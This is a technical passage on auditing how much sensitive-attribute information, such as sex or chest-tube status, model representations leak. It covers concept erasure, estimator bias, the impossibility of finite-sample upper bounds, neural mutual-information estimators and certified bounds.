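Developers who want to remove an attribute from existing representations face the same choice of attackers. LEACE, a widely used method, changes the vectors as little as possible while giving the groups the same average vector. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that even the best linear probe performs at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. An auditor who reports this as a successful test has only confirmed that the software worked. LEACE would leave the two bits of the exclusive-or unchanged, because each bit already has the same average in both groups.

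He and colleagues show that equal averages across a population can hide differences within subgroups. In their medical example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays instead of the images so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment and is strongly associated with the diagnosis.

Let Y be the diagnosis and suppose that, among people with the same diagnosis, the average vector doesn't depend on S. Write m₁ and m₀ for the average vectors with and without a collapsed lung. The difference between the average vectors of the two S groups is then

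[P(Y=1|S=1) − P(Y=1|S=0)] (m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. When S and Y are associated, the bracket is not zero, so m₁ and m₀ would have to be equal, and linear models could no longer detect the diagnosis. A method that prevents linear models from detecting S across the population must therefore either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave linear leakage of S among people with the same diagnosis.

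In tests on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, every model showed such leakage after LEACE. On the chest X-rays, an attack on the erased vectors did worse at detecting chest tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. That might have reassured an auditor, but attackers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis without increasing leakage within diagnoses beyond a margin set in advance. Its guarantee still covers only linear attackers on the fitting data.

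Protection against nonlinear attackers is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes nonlinear dependence gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. Less was lost in representations from more capable models, which separate characteristics more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees against nonlinear attackers from two conditions, reconstruction of the original representation and statistical independence from the attribute. Independence means that the erased version has zero mutual information with the attribute, and by the data processing inequality, so does anything computed from that version alone. Independence is difficult to achieve and verify with real data.

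### Does easier extraction count as leakage?

Suppose a model's only input is a CV, and detecting the applicant's sex from the CV takes a large neural network. A linear probe can detect the applicant's sex from the model's representation of the CV. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is leakage.

One argument for counting easier extraction as leakage is that real attackers have limited time, data and computing power. If a company decrypted patients' records and published them, it could hardly defend itself by saying that the encrypted files had contained the same information. People also build simple models on top of shared representations, as in the chest X-ray example, so what a linear probe can find is close to what they will find with little effort.

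One objection is that the model has revealed nothing that wasn't in the CV. If the model is public, anyone who has the CV can easily run it and obtain the same representation. The result also depends on the chosen family of predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different under a limited predictor and identical under a more flexible one, so a ranking of models by leakage may change with the probe. A company could even encrypt its representations to bring usable information close to zero, then give the key to anyone it chose.

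Whether easier extraction counts as leakage depends largely on who receives the representation. A recruiter who already has the CV and can run the model gains almost nothing from it. An outside firm that receives only the vectors and has a few hundred labelled examples may be able to infer sex only because extraction is easier, and calling it leakage is then reasonable. Easier extraction is not evidence in either case that the model drew on side information. An auditor who reports an increase in usable information should therefore state the family of predictors, the amount of labelled data and the recipient that these are meant to represent.

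## What can a finite sample establish about leakage?

In practice an auditor has only a sample of N people, and an estimate from that sample can show a breach even when neither the input nor the representation contains any information about S.

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to treat the sample as the whole population. The auditor sorts the representations into categories, counts the women and men in each one, and puts the observed proportions into the formula for I(S;Z). This plug-in estimate is too high on average. If S and Z are independent, the excess is about

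(k_S − 1)(k_Z − 1) / (2N) nats

where k_S and k_Z are the numbers of categories.

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model on 10,000 applicants, half of them women, and both the CVs and the model's representations are independent of sex. The auditor groups the CVs into 50 bins and the representations into 1,000 clusters. The formula gives about 0.0025 nats for the input and 0.050 nats for the representation, so the representation appears to leak 20 times as much as the input, although the true mutual information with sex is zero for both.

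The excess comes from chance imbalances. A cluster of ten people contains exactly five women and five men only about a quarter of the time, and the plug-in estimate counts any other split as information about sex. A cluster of 200 people is usually much closer to even.

A second sample of 10,000 applicants wouldn't expose the error, because the estimate for the clusters has a standard deviation of only about 0.002 nats and would come out almost the same. Other measures have the same problem. With ten people in every cluster, the sample total variation distance between women and men averages about 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the 50 bins. An auditor who trusted the cluster figure would warn of a possible 25-point gap in decisions when no decision based on Z could produce any gap.

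### Shuffling the labels

The auditor can estimate the bias by shuffling the recorded sexes among the applicants and recalculating the estimate. Shuffling breaks any link between sex and representation but keeps the clusters and their sizes, so the average over many shuffles shows how large the estimate would be by chance. In the example this average is about 0.050 nats, and subtracting it from the original estimate leaves roughly zero. If the auditor used S to form the clusters, they have to form them again after each shuffle.

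The correction is less accurate when S and Z are strongly related. If every cluster contained only women or only men, the plug-in estimate would equal the entropy of S in the sample, about 0.69 nats, and chance could not raise it further. Subtracting 0.05 nats would then make the estimate too low.

The shuffles also test whether Z contains any information about S. A positive result is not evidence of a breach, because if a CV reveals S, a representation computed from it should also contain some information about S.

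### A function that memorises the sample

The bias grows as the categories become finer, up to the extreme of one category per person. A language model's representations of different CVs normally fall at this extreme.

The sample value of maximal correlation then can't distinguish leakage from chance. Let g(Z) be 1 for every woman's vector in the sample and 0 for every man's. This function has a correlation of exactly 1 with S in the sample, even if the sex labels were assigned at random. Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, note that the sample value of maximal correlation is almost always 1, whatever the data.

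The CVs are also all different, so the sample maximal correlation is 1 for the input as well. Plug-in mutual information equals the entropy of S in the sample for both the input and the representation. An audit that compared these values would always find them equal, which the data processing inequality allows, so it would pass every model, whether or not the model used side information.

### Lower bounds from new people

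A memorised function is useless for predicting the sex of anyone outside the sample, so an auditor can train a probe on some people and score it on others.

Suppose the probe is right for 71% of 1,000 women and 71% of 1,000 men who were not in its training data. The auditor can be 95% confident that the probe's balanced accuracy in the population is at least 69.3%. The best possible attack must do at least as well, so the total variation distance between the groups is at least 2 × 0.693 − 1, or about 0.39. This bound holds for any distribution, any number of dimensions and any method of training the probe, as long as the test applicants are a random sample from the population.

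*Floodgate* (Zhang and Janson, 2020) uses the same idea to bound the share of variance that the best predictor explains. In the simplest case, when S is binary, the correlation between a probe's output and S can't exceed the maximal correlation, so a lower confidence limit for the probe's correlation is also one for the maximal correlation. The limit is valid even if the probe is bad, and it tightens as the probe improves.

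### Why there is no matching upper bound

A low probe score might mean that Z contains little information about S, or only that the probe failed to detect it. An auditor who wants to certify low leakage needs an upper bound on that information, and no useful upper bound computed from a finite sample is valid for all continuous distributions.

To see why, start with a population in which half the people are women and Z is independent of sex. Then construct a second population with the same distribution of representations:

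1. Divide the space of representations into ten billion cells of equal probability.
2. Toss a fair coin once for each cell.
3. Make everyone in a "heads" cell a woman and everyone in a "tails" cell a man.

In the second population, Z determines sex. Mutual information is almost exactly ln 2, the maximum for a binary attribute, and the total variation distance is 1.

Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 people from the second population. The chance that any two share a cell is at most 0.5%. If no two do, each person's sex is the result of a separate coin toss, as in the first population, so the auditor can't tell which population the sample came from.

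A valid 95% upper limit must reach the true value, about ln 2, in at least 95% of samples from the second population. It must therefore also reach that value in at least 94.5% of samples from the first, where the true leakage is zero. Using more cells brings this figure as close to 95% as we like. The argument also works when S and Z are dependent, if each cell's coin lands heads with a probability equal to the share of women in that cell. So the upper limit is nearly always the trivial one, whatever the true leakage.

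Stored vectors have finite precision and so aren't strictly continuous, but the argument only requires that a sample rarely contains the same vector twice. A vector containing a well-encrypted copy of the applicant's sex would look much like the second population to anyone without the key, so we can't dismiss that population just because nobody expects sex to alternate at random between microscopic cells. Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about the model that we can't confirm from the sample.

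### Earlier versions of the impossibility

Statisticians have known about this kind of obstacle since at least 1956, when Bahadur and Savage showed that useful inference about a mean is impossible without restricting the distribution. A value too rare to appear in the sample can still be large enough to move the mean by any amount. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) traces later results back to Bahadur and Savage's.

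Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that a sample can often bound a quantity in one direction even when it can't in the other. An analyst can be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally can't set an upper limit on the number, because a sample can miss small peaks. Donoho's method considers every distribution compatible with the sample and reports the smallest value the quantity takes among them. For leakage, the largest value would always be the maximum possible.

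Zhang and Janson reach the same conclusion for explained variance. An upper confidence limit valid for every distribution will usually exceed the true value by at least the variance that the best predictor leaves unexplained. If the auditor is not controlling for other variables, the limit will therefore usually be at least the total variance of S, which the auditor could have given as a limit without looking at any representations. This is true even if the auditor knows the exact distribution of the representations.

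Security researchers face this problem when they test a system whose workings they can't see. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate an attacker can achieve when guessing a secret from the system's output. Some learning methods have error rates that approach the Bayes risk for every distribution as the sample grows. But no method can guarantee how close its error rate is to the Bayes risk at a given sample size, and the best method depends on the system.

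In one simulation with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, nearby outputs tended to come from the same secret. A nearest-neighbour rule, which guesses the secret behind the most similar earlier output, needed 333 examples to converge, while simple counting needed 35,016. On a system designed to mislead the nearest-neighbour rule, the rule needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908.

Letting the auditor decide when to stop collecting data doesn't solve the problem either. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) studied estimators of ε, a number that limits how much a change in one person's data can alter the probability of any output. They proved that for any estimator that eventually stops, any size of error, and any probability below 1, some system makes the estimator wrong by at least that much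 with at least that probability. Guarantees are possible if the output's distribution changes smoothly, but a company that lies about smoothness can make the estimator confirm a false privacy claim.

*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of attacks that identify which websites people visit, tried to limit the best attacker's success by using a classical result of Cover and Hart. For a binary secret, if the nearest-neighbour rule has error rate R with unlimited data, the best possible error rate is at least

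½(1 − √(1 − 2R))

If the nearest-neighbour error approached 40% as the sample grew, every attacker would be wrong at least about 27.6% of the time. But the error measured on a finite sample can be far from its limit. In the ten-billion-cell population, the nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong about half the time with a sample of 10,000 people, so the formula would give a lowest possible error of about 50%, when the true figure is zero.

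The auditor has only each applicant's recorded sex, not the probability of S for each representation. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out that the best possible error is the average, over all cases, of the probability of the less likely label. If the auditor knew the exact probability that each applicant is a woman, they could average the smaller of the two probabilities for each applicant, and the error of this estimate would shrink in proportion to 1/√N in any number of dimensions.

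Assuming smoothness helps much less when the representation has many dimensions. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives an estimator of the best possible error whose mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2γ/(γ+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and γ describes how smooth the distributions are. With γ = 1 and a vector of 3,072 numbers, halving this bound would take more than 10⁴⁶² times as many people. In simulations, *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) found that estimators often need many more samples than the theoretical minimum, the number a perfect classifier would need to measure its own error rate.

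### Comparing two lower bounds

Suppose held-out probes show that I(S;X) is at least 0.10 nats and I(S;Z) is at least 0.15 nats. These results do not establish a breach of the inequality, because two lower bounds do not determine which true value is larger. Both true values could be 0.20 nats, for example, with the input probe finding only half of the available information.

To prove a breach, the auditor would need a lower bound for the representation that exceeds an upper bound for the input. To confirm the relative guarantee from data, the auditor would need a lower bound for the input at least as high as an upper bound for the representation. Both tasks require an upper bound, which a sample alone can't provide when both X and Z are effectively continuous. More data improve only the lower bounds.

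The comparison is easier when the variables take only a few values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives two-sided intervals that hold for any distribution on a finite set of categories. One of its examples has the same numbers as the binary feature that matches S 90% of the time, where the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's sharper method gave an interval from 0.516 to 0.551 bits.

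The intervals widen quickly as the number of categories grows. For the 1,000 clusters and 10,000 applicants above, their simpler formula gives an interval that covers every possible value from 0 to ln 2. Even a tighter upper limit for the clusters would not apply to the original vectors, because clustering can discard information about S. Since the clusters are computed from the vectors, the data processing inequality ensures that a lower limit for the clusters also applies to the vectors.

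### Attributes with very many values

Lower bounds on mutual information have a limit of their own. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number B. The procedure must be valid for every distribution, meaning that B is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for any distribution and any N of at least 50,

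B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose all N sampled people have different values of S. The population might have an unlimited number of values, or only a fixed multiple of N² equally common ones. By the birthday problem calculation, a sample from the smaller set would probably contain no repeats either. The entropy of the smaller set is 2 ln N plus a constant, and a valid lower bound has to allow for this possibility.

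For sex, the limit makes almost no difference. With 10,000 people it is about 23.4 nats, and a binary attribute has an entropy of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A weak probe or a small test set will reduce an auditor's lower bound long before this theorem restricts it. The same applies to religion or nationality recorded in a few hundred categories, which has an entropy of less than 7 nats.

The limit does matter for an attribute such as a genetic profile. A profile that records one of three variants at each of 200 places in the genome can have an entropy of up to 220 nats. To show with a bound of this kind that a representation contains the whole profile, an auditor would need about 10⁴⁶ people. The 64-bit secret in Smith's example has an entropy of 44.4 nats, and showing that a representation contains all of it would take about 350 million samples. An auditor can still show that such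 a representation leaks a great deal, but not how much. The theorem covers every method of calculating B, including the neural estimators that auditors use for long vectors.

### Why obeying the inequality makes a measure unstable

The lack of upper bounds is connected to the data processing inequality. A measure that obeys the inequality is unchanged by one-to-one transformations. In *The Earth Mover's Correlation*, Móri and Székely (2020) restate their theorem that no measure with this invariance can be weakly continuous. A measure is weakly continuous if, whenever a sequence of distributions becomes indistinguishable from a limit distribution at any fixed level of detail, the measure's values approach its value at the limit.

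A fair coin toss S shows the conflict. Let Z be a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, whose first digit is S and whose other digits are independent fair coin tosses. Suppose we move the first digit to position n and shift digits 2 through n one place to the left. This transformation is one-to-one, so an invariant measure keeps its value. But S changes the transformed number by only 2^-n, so as n grows, the joint distribution of S and the transformed Z approaches one in which they are independent. If the measure is zero only under independence, it has the same positive value for every n and drops to zero at the limit.

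The table shows what happens to three measures as the digit moves.

| Position of S in Z | Mutual information | Maximal correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st digit | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2nd digit | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.44 |
| 10th digit | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.0017 |
| 20th digit | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.0000017 |

The example transforms only Z, so it also applies to measures that obey the inequality in one direction, such as Chatterjee's coefficient with S as the target. *On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures* (Ansari and Fuchs, 2025) describes a sequence of pairs of continuous variables for which this coefficient is always 1, although the pairs approach independence, where it is 0. One such sequence comes from putting all the probability on the diagonal of a square, cutting the square into vertical strips and shuffling them. Each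 variable still determines the other, but with enough strips the points can look evenly scattered over the square.

*On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (Bücher and Dette, 2024) shows that the coefficient can take any value for nearly independent pairs of variables. For example, mixing 80% of a finely shuffled distribution with 20% of an independent one gives a coefficient of 0.64. Bücher and Dette also consider confidence intervals whose endpoints vary continuously with the data. If such a 95% interval is valid for all pairs of continuous variables, then at least 90% of the time it contains every value from the true coefficient up to 1. As with probes, only the lower end of such an interval can be informative.

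Mutual information has the same asymmetry, so Donoho's argument applies to it. An arbitrarily small change to a distribution can increase mutual information a lot but can't reduce it much.

These results concern the worst case. Bücher and Dette say that useful intervals may still exist if the sample size needed for accuracy can depend on the distribution. Ansari and Fuchs prove that Chatterjee's coefficient changes continuously in many standard models, including one where the target equals the predictor plus a varying amount of independent noise.

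### The price of distance correlation

Móri and Székely would give up the invariance and keep continuity. With Arató, they argue that statisticians can't rely on a measure that might fall from 1 to 0 after a tiny change in the distribution. They prefer distance correlation, which is zero only under independence and is weakly continuous if the variables don't take extreme values too often.

To calculate the squared distance correlation, the auditor finds, for each pair of people, the distance between their representations and the distance between their values of S. The auditor then adjusts both tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies matching entries and averages the products. A final division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

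In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), Ozair, Lynch and colleagues make a similar choice when they train representations. They object that mutual information ignores distances and can be large even when the underlying data differ very little, so they replace it with a measure based on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

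An auditor who uses distance correlation gives up the data processing inequality. In the table, a representation with S in the tenth digit has a distance correlation of 0.0017, which looks like almost no leakage. A company that received these representations could move the digit to the front without any side information, and the distance correlation would rise to 0.89. A small distance correlation therefore doesn't limit what someone else can do with Z.

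Distance correlation also depends on how the auditor measures distance. It stays the same if every distance in Z doubles, but it can change if only one of the numbers in Z doubles. Móri and Székely prove that this is unavoidable, because in two or more dimensions no continuous measure stays the same under even just the transformations that stretch or skew the space. For the input, the auditor must choose a distance between CVs, and distance correlation doesn't work for every choice. The earth mover's correlation works for any distance, but Arató and colleagues note that it takes much longer to compute.

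## Do estimates on high-dimensional data obey the inequality?

Estimates of mutual information can break the data processing inequality even when the true values obey it. For long vectors, researchers now usually estimate mutual information by training a neural network, and several papers have used the inequality to test these estimators.

### Turning mutual information into a score

To estimate I(S;Z), the auditor makes two kinds of pair from one sample. A matched pair contains an applicant's representation and sex. In a mismatched pair, the sex is that of someone picked at random. The two kinds are indistinguishable if S and Z are independent, and become easier to tell apart the more S and Z depend on each other.

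*DEMI* (Liao, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of s and z from mismatched ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that a pair is matched should approach the ratio p(s,z) / (p(s)p(z)). The average logarithm of those odds over new matched pairs then approaches the mutual information.

MINE, an earlier method, trains a network to give each pair a score T that makes this quantity as large as possible:

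(average of T over matched pairs) − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

With exact averages, this value cannot exceed I(S;Z) for any score, and it equals I(S;Z) when the score is the logarithm of the ratio above. For the input that matches a fair-coin S 90% of the time, a crude score of 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ gives 0.40 bits. The best score, ln 1.8 for agreement and ln 0.2 for disagreement, gives the true value of 0.531 bits.

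When S is binary, the ratio is P(s|z)/P(s), so any probe that outputs probabilities supplies a score. With that score, the second term is zero, and the lower bound is the same one an auditor gets from the probe's logarithmic loss. For an attribute such as sex, a neural estimator of this kind is therefore effectively a probe.

### Where each type of estimator goes wrong

In practice the averages are estimated from samples, and the average over mismatched pairs can be very noisy. Suppose S has 1,000 equally common values and Z reveals it exactly. The ratio is 1,000 for mismatched pairs that happen to agree and 0 for all others, so its true average is 1. But a training batch of 128 mismatched pairs contains no agreeing pair about 88% of the time, and the sample average is then 0.

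Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this noise grows exponentially with the true information. Even with the best possible score, the variance of the average over n independent mismatched pairs is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is in nats. The proof is short. The variance of the ratio over mismatched pairs equals its average over matched pairs, minus 1. That average is at least e raised to the average log ratio, which is e^I. At 10 nats and with 128 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 13, for a quantity whose true value is 1.

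Other estimators avoid the noise but make different errors:

- **InfoNCE** trains a network to pick out each person's true partner from a batch of n. It divides the true pair's score by the average score in the batch, which includes the true pair, so the result can't exceed n and the estimate can't exceed log n. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits.
- **SMILE**, Song and Ermon's own method, limits how large or small e^T can be in the mismatched average. In one of their tests this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with a similar estimator, with about the same bias. But the clipped formula is no longer a lower bound, so it can overshoot.
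- **Generative estimators** model the distribution of the pairs and the distribution of each variable separately, then subtract. The errors in the separate models need not cancel, and when the true information is small they can swamp it.

For two groups of equal size, the ratio never exceeds 2, so the variance of the mismatched average is at most 1/n. The true information is at most 1 bit, far below InfoNCE's ceiling for any ordinary batch. In an audit for leakage of sex, the exponential variance and the ceiling therefore matter little, and much less than the trouble generative estimators have with small amounts of information.

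### Three tests of consistency

Nobody knows the true mutual information between real images, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates at least behave like mutual information. They proposed three tests:

1. **Independence.** The estimate is zero for independent variables.
2. **Data processing.** Processing the variables doesn't raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy alongside the original leaves it about the same.
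3. **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the same problem give twice the estimate for one.

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The basic set-up estimates the mutual information between an image and a copy with only the top t rows visible. With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero. By the data processing inequality, it should never fall as t grows, because anyone with the top ten rows can produce the top seven.

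The data processing test pairs two copies of an image with two masked copies, one showing t rows and the other t − 3. The second masked copy adds no information to the first, so the ratio of this estimate to the estimate for a single image and the t-row copy should be 1. The additivity test uses two unrelated images, and the ratio should be 2.

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
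|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed |
| Generative | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |

None of the estimators passed all three tests. For the estimators that score pairs, the additivity ratio fell towards 1 as more rows became visible. An estimator that has reached its ceiling on one image would behave this way, since a second image can't raise the estimate. Song and Ermon suspected that numerical instability caused MINE's data processing failure and that a generative model's limited capacity caused the other.

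### The estimators of 2025

Several newer estimators have repeated these tests on MNIST, with mixed results.

*A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) tries to fix the generative approach. It estimates mutual information as the entropy of one variable minus its entropy given the other. Both entropy estimates come from a single normalizing flow, a network that turns data into standard normal noise by reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the network gives a probability density for every data point. Switching off the connections from the second variable turns the conditional estimate into the unconditional one. Because the two estimates share most of the network, their errors should partly cancel.

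The method did well on normally distributed data with 20 to 100 dimensions, where estimators that score pairs tended to give values that were too low. On MNIST, it passed the additivity test except when zero or three rows were visible, but it did poorly on the data processing test. Ni and Lotz had first compressed the images with an autoencoder, a network that encodes data in fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They suspect that the autoencoder's limited capacity was the cause. They leave discrete variables, such as sex, to future work.

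MMG, by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In the hiring case, an auditor would add noise to the representation and train a network to remove it, telling the network the applicant's sex about half the time. If knowing the sex helps, the representation must depend on it. The mutual information is exactly half the area between two error curves:

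I(S;Z) = ½ ∫ [error without S − error with S] dγ

where each error is the smallest achievable mean squared error and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, from zero to infinity. The formula also holds when S is discrete.

Yu and colleagues report that MMG passed all three tests, as did MINDE, an earlier diffusion estimator. The best version of MMG also succeeded on 39 of 40 synthetic tasks with known answers, compared with 35 for MINDE. But the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each number of visible rows. The tests therefore compared images that different networks had compressed, so the passes are evidence about the whole procedure, including the autoencoders.

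MMG's estimate is also neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the network's errors can raise or lower it. On one task with extreme values and a true answer of 0.45 nats, two versions of MMG averaged about 0.77 nats, with a standard deviation above 1 nat. That average exceeds the maximum possible for a binary attribute, about 0.69 nats. Another version has much lower variance but underestimates when the true information is high.

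In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate mutual information directly from a dataset, without a formula. They trained it on about 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples of variables with 2 to 32 dimensions. The network's mean squared error was about a tenth of that of a standard nearest-neighbour method on families of distributions used in training, and about a fifth on new families.

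Even so, MIST passed only the independence test, and only roughly. It failed the data processing and additivity tests, and its ratios varied widely. An estimator can thus be more accurate than its rivals on benchmarks and still violate the inequality. Nothing in MIST's training required it to satisfy the inequality, and Gritsai and colleagues suggest penalising violations during training. They also say that discrete data is likely to be difficult.

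One version of MIST predicts a range for the mutual information, but the top of that range is not a safe upper limit on leakage. On new families of distributions, the true value was above the range 27.5% of the time.

### When high-dimensional estimates are accurate

An auditor also needs to know when an estimate is likely to be close to the truth. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that accuracy depends less on how many dimensions the vectors have than on how many hidden variables link them.

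In their main experiment, Abdelaleem and colleagues used random neural networks to turn ten hidden variables, which carried 4 bits of shared information, into two vectors of 500 numbers each. The estimators InfoNCE and SMILE recovered about 4 bits from a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. When the researchers spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, InfoNCE found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 variables, it stayed far below the true value. Each variable carried 0.4 bits when there were ten but only 0.008 bits when there were 500, which was too little to detect.

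They recommend a procedure with a built-in warning:

1. Track the estimate on held-out data, and stop training where it peaks. Report the estimate on the training data at that point.
2. Split the sample into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information from each part.
3. Increase the number of dimensions the network uses internally until the estimates stop rising.
4. If the estimates change in a straight line with the number of parts, extend the line to unlimited data. Otherwise, report that estimation failed.

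They tried this on pairs of distorted digit images, 784 pixels each, that shared only the identity of the digit. The true mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. They warn that a straight line doesn't guarantee a good estimate if the network is too limited or its training is unstable.

In the earlier population with ten billion cells, a network cannot learn from 10,000 people how to compute the probability that S = 1 given Z. This is a problem even when S is binary, which seems to be the ideal case because that single number captures all of S's dependence on Z.

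Another of their experiments shows how an apparent breach of the inequality can arise. They estimated the information shared by two noisy photographs of the same class of object. Each photograph consisted of 3,072 numbers, the same length as the Llama representations described earlier. They either trained the whole network from raw pixels or started from the features of a fixed image classifier already trained on far more data. The estimates from features soon settled at about 3 bits for ten classes and 4 bits for 100. The estimates from pixels were still rising at about 100,000 samples.

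With a smaller sample, the features appear to share more information than the pixels they came from, which the inequality rules out for the true values. A neural estimate, like usable information, can rise when processing makes a pattern easier to find.

### Checking the estimator in an audit

If an estimate rises along a chain known to be Markov, and sampling error can't explain the rise, the estimator is faulty. An auditor can create such a chain by rerunning the model on the recorded CV alone. If the recomputed representation still appears to reveal more about sex than the CV does, the excess is an estimation error, most likely because the estimate for the CV is too low.

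Passing Song and Ermon's tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. An estimator that always reported half the true value would pass all three. If it reported 0.02 nats, the true value would be 0.04 nats, and the upper bound on the gap in decisions between groups of equal size would be 0.28 instead of 0.20.

Passing a test on images is also weak evidence that an estimator would pass on CVs. The tests above use images or synthetic distributions, and none measures a binary attribute in a language model's representations. Gritsai and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations used fewer than five distributions and at least 10,000 samples, and that those in higher dimensions mainly used normal distributions.

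The auditor can instead calibrate the estimator on the audited vectors, by processing them in ways whose effect is known:

- **Add noise.** Add random noise to every vector, then add more noise to the result. Information about S can't rise at either step, whether or not the original vectors contain side information. A rising estimate is possible in practice, for instance if the noise stops the network from memorising individual vectors.
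- **Blank some vectors.** Replace a random half of the vectors with blanks. The true information about S is then exactly half of what it was, so the estimate should halve too.
- **Plant a signal.** Toss a fair coin for each applicant and append to the vector a bit that matches the coin 90% of the time. The extended vector contains exactly 0.531 bits about the coin, whatever else is in it. Flipping the appended bit for a random 10% of applicants lowers this to 0.320 bits.

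The estimator that halves every value would pass the first two checks but fail the third, where it would give 0.27 bits instead of 0.531. An error in either estimate can create or hide an excess, so the auditor also needs to calibrate the estimator used on the CVs, for example by deleting random words instead of adding noise.

A planted bit in its own column is easy to find, but a model may encode sex in a way that is harder to find. The auditor can make the check harder by planting the signal as the exclusive-or of two bits, which no linear probe can detect. Even so, an estimator that finds every planted signal could still miss an encoding the auditor had not thought of.

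## Which bounds on leakage can be certified from data?

A sample alone gives no useful upper bound on leakage when almost every applicant has a different vector, because sex could depend on the vector in a pattern too fine for the sample to show. To rule out such patterns and make an upper bound possible, a developer can limit the representation to a few values or add noise to it, or an auditor can make assumptions about the attacker or about how S depends on Z.

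*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) argues that a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions keeps all of its input's information about S, even when it is trained to hide S.

### A finite set of cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) replaces the neural network with a decision tree. The tree sorts people by questions about their records, such as whether they are over 24. Everyone who reaches the same end point, or cell, gets the same representation. The training algorithm favours questions that separate people by the outcome of interest, such as a high income, while keeping the mix of groups in each cell even.

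The aim is a certificate, an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence on the gap in positive decisions that any classifier could produce from the cells. The largest possible gap is the total variation distance, which is twice the best attacker's balanced accuracy minus 1. With a finite set of cells, that balanced accuracy is a sum:

Σ P(cell) × max{ P(S=1|cell) / 2P(S=1), P(S=0|cell) / 2P(S=0) }

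FARE bounds the parts of this sum on three separate sets of people:

1. On the training data, find a lower confidence limit for each group's share of the population. These limits may fail with probability 0.5%.
2. On validation data that played no part in building the tree, count the groups in each cell and compute an upper limit for the larger term in the braces. The cells share a 4% chance of failure.
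3. On test data, average these limits over people according to their cells, then add a margin for sampling error. This step may fail with probability 0.5%.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 women and 10,000 men, so each group's share of the population is at least 49.0%. The validation data contain 10,000 applicants in three cells:

| Cell | Applicants | Women | Upper limit for the larger term |
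|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.632 |

In cell 1, the observed share of women is 60%, with an upper limit of 61.9%. Dividing that limit by twice 0.490 gives 0.632. If 10,000 test applicants fall into the cells in the same proportions, the average limit is 0.613 and the margin is about 0.002. Adding them shows that the best balanced accuracy is at most 0.615. The certificate is therefore 0.23, compared with a gap of 0.16 in the validation data.

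The certificate also bounds mutual information. For a binary attribute, the remaining uncertainty in bits is at least twice the best attacker's error rate. If the groups are the same size, a total variation distance of at most 0.23 means the cells carry at most 0.23 bits about sex.

### A simpler limit for few values

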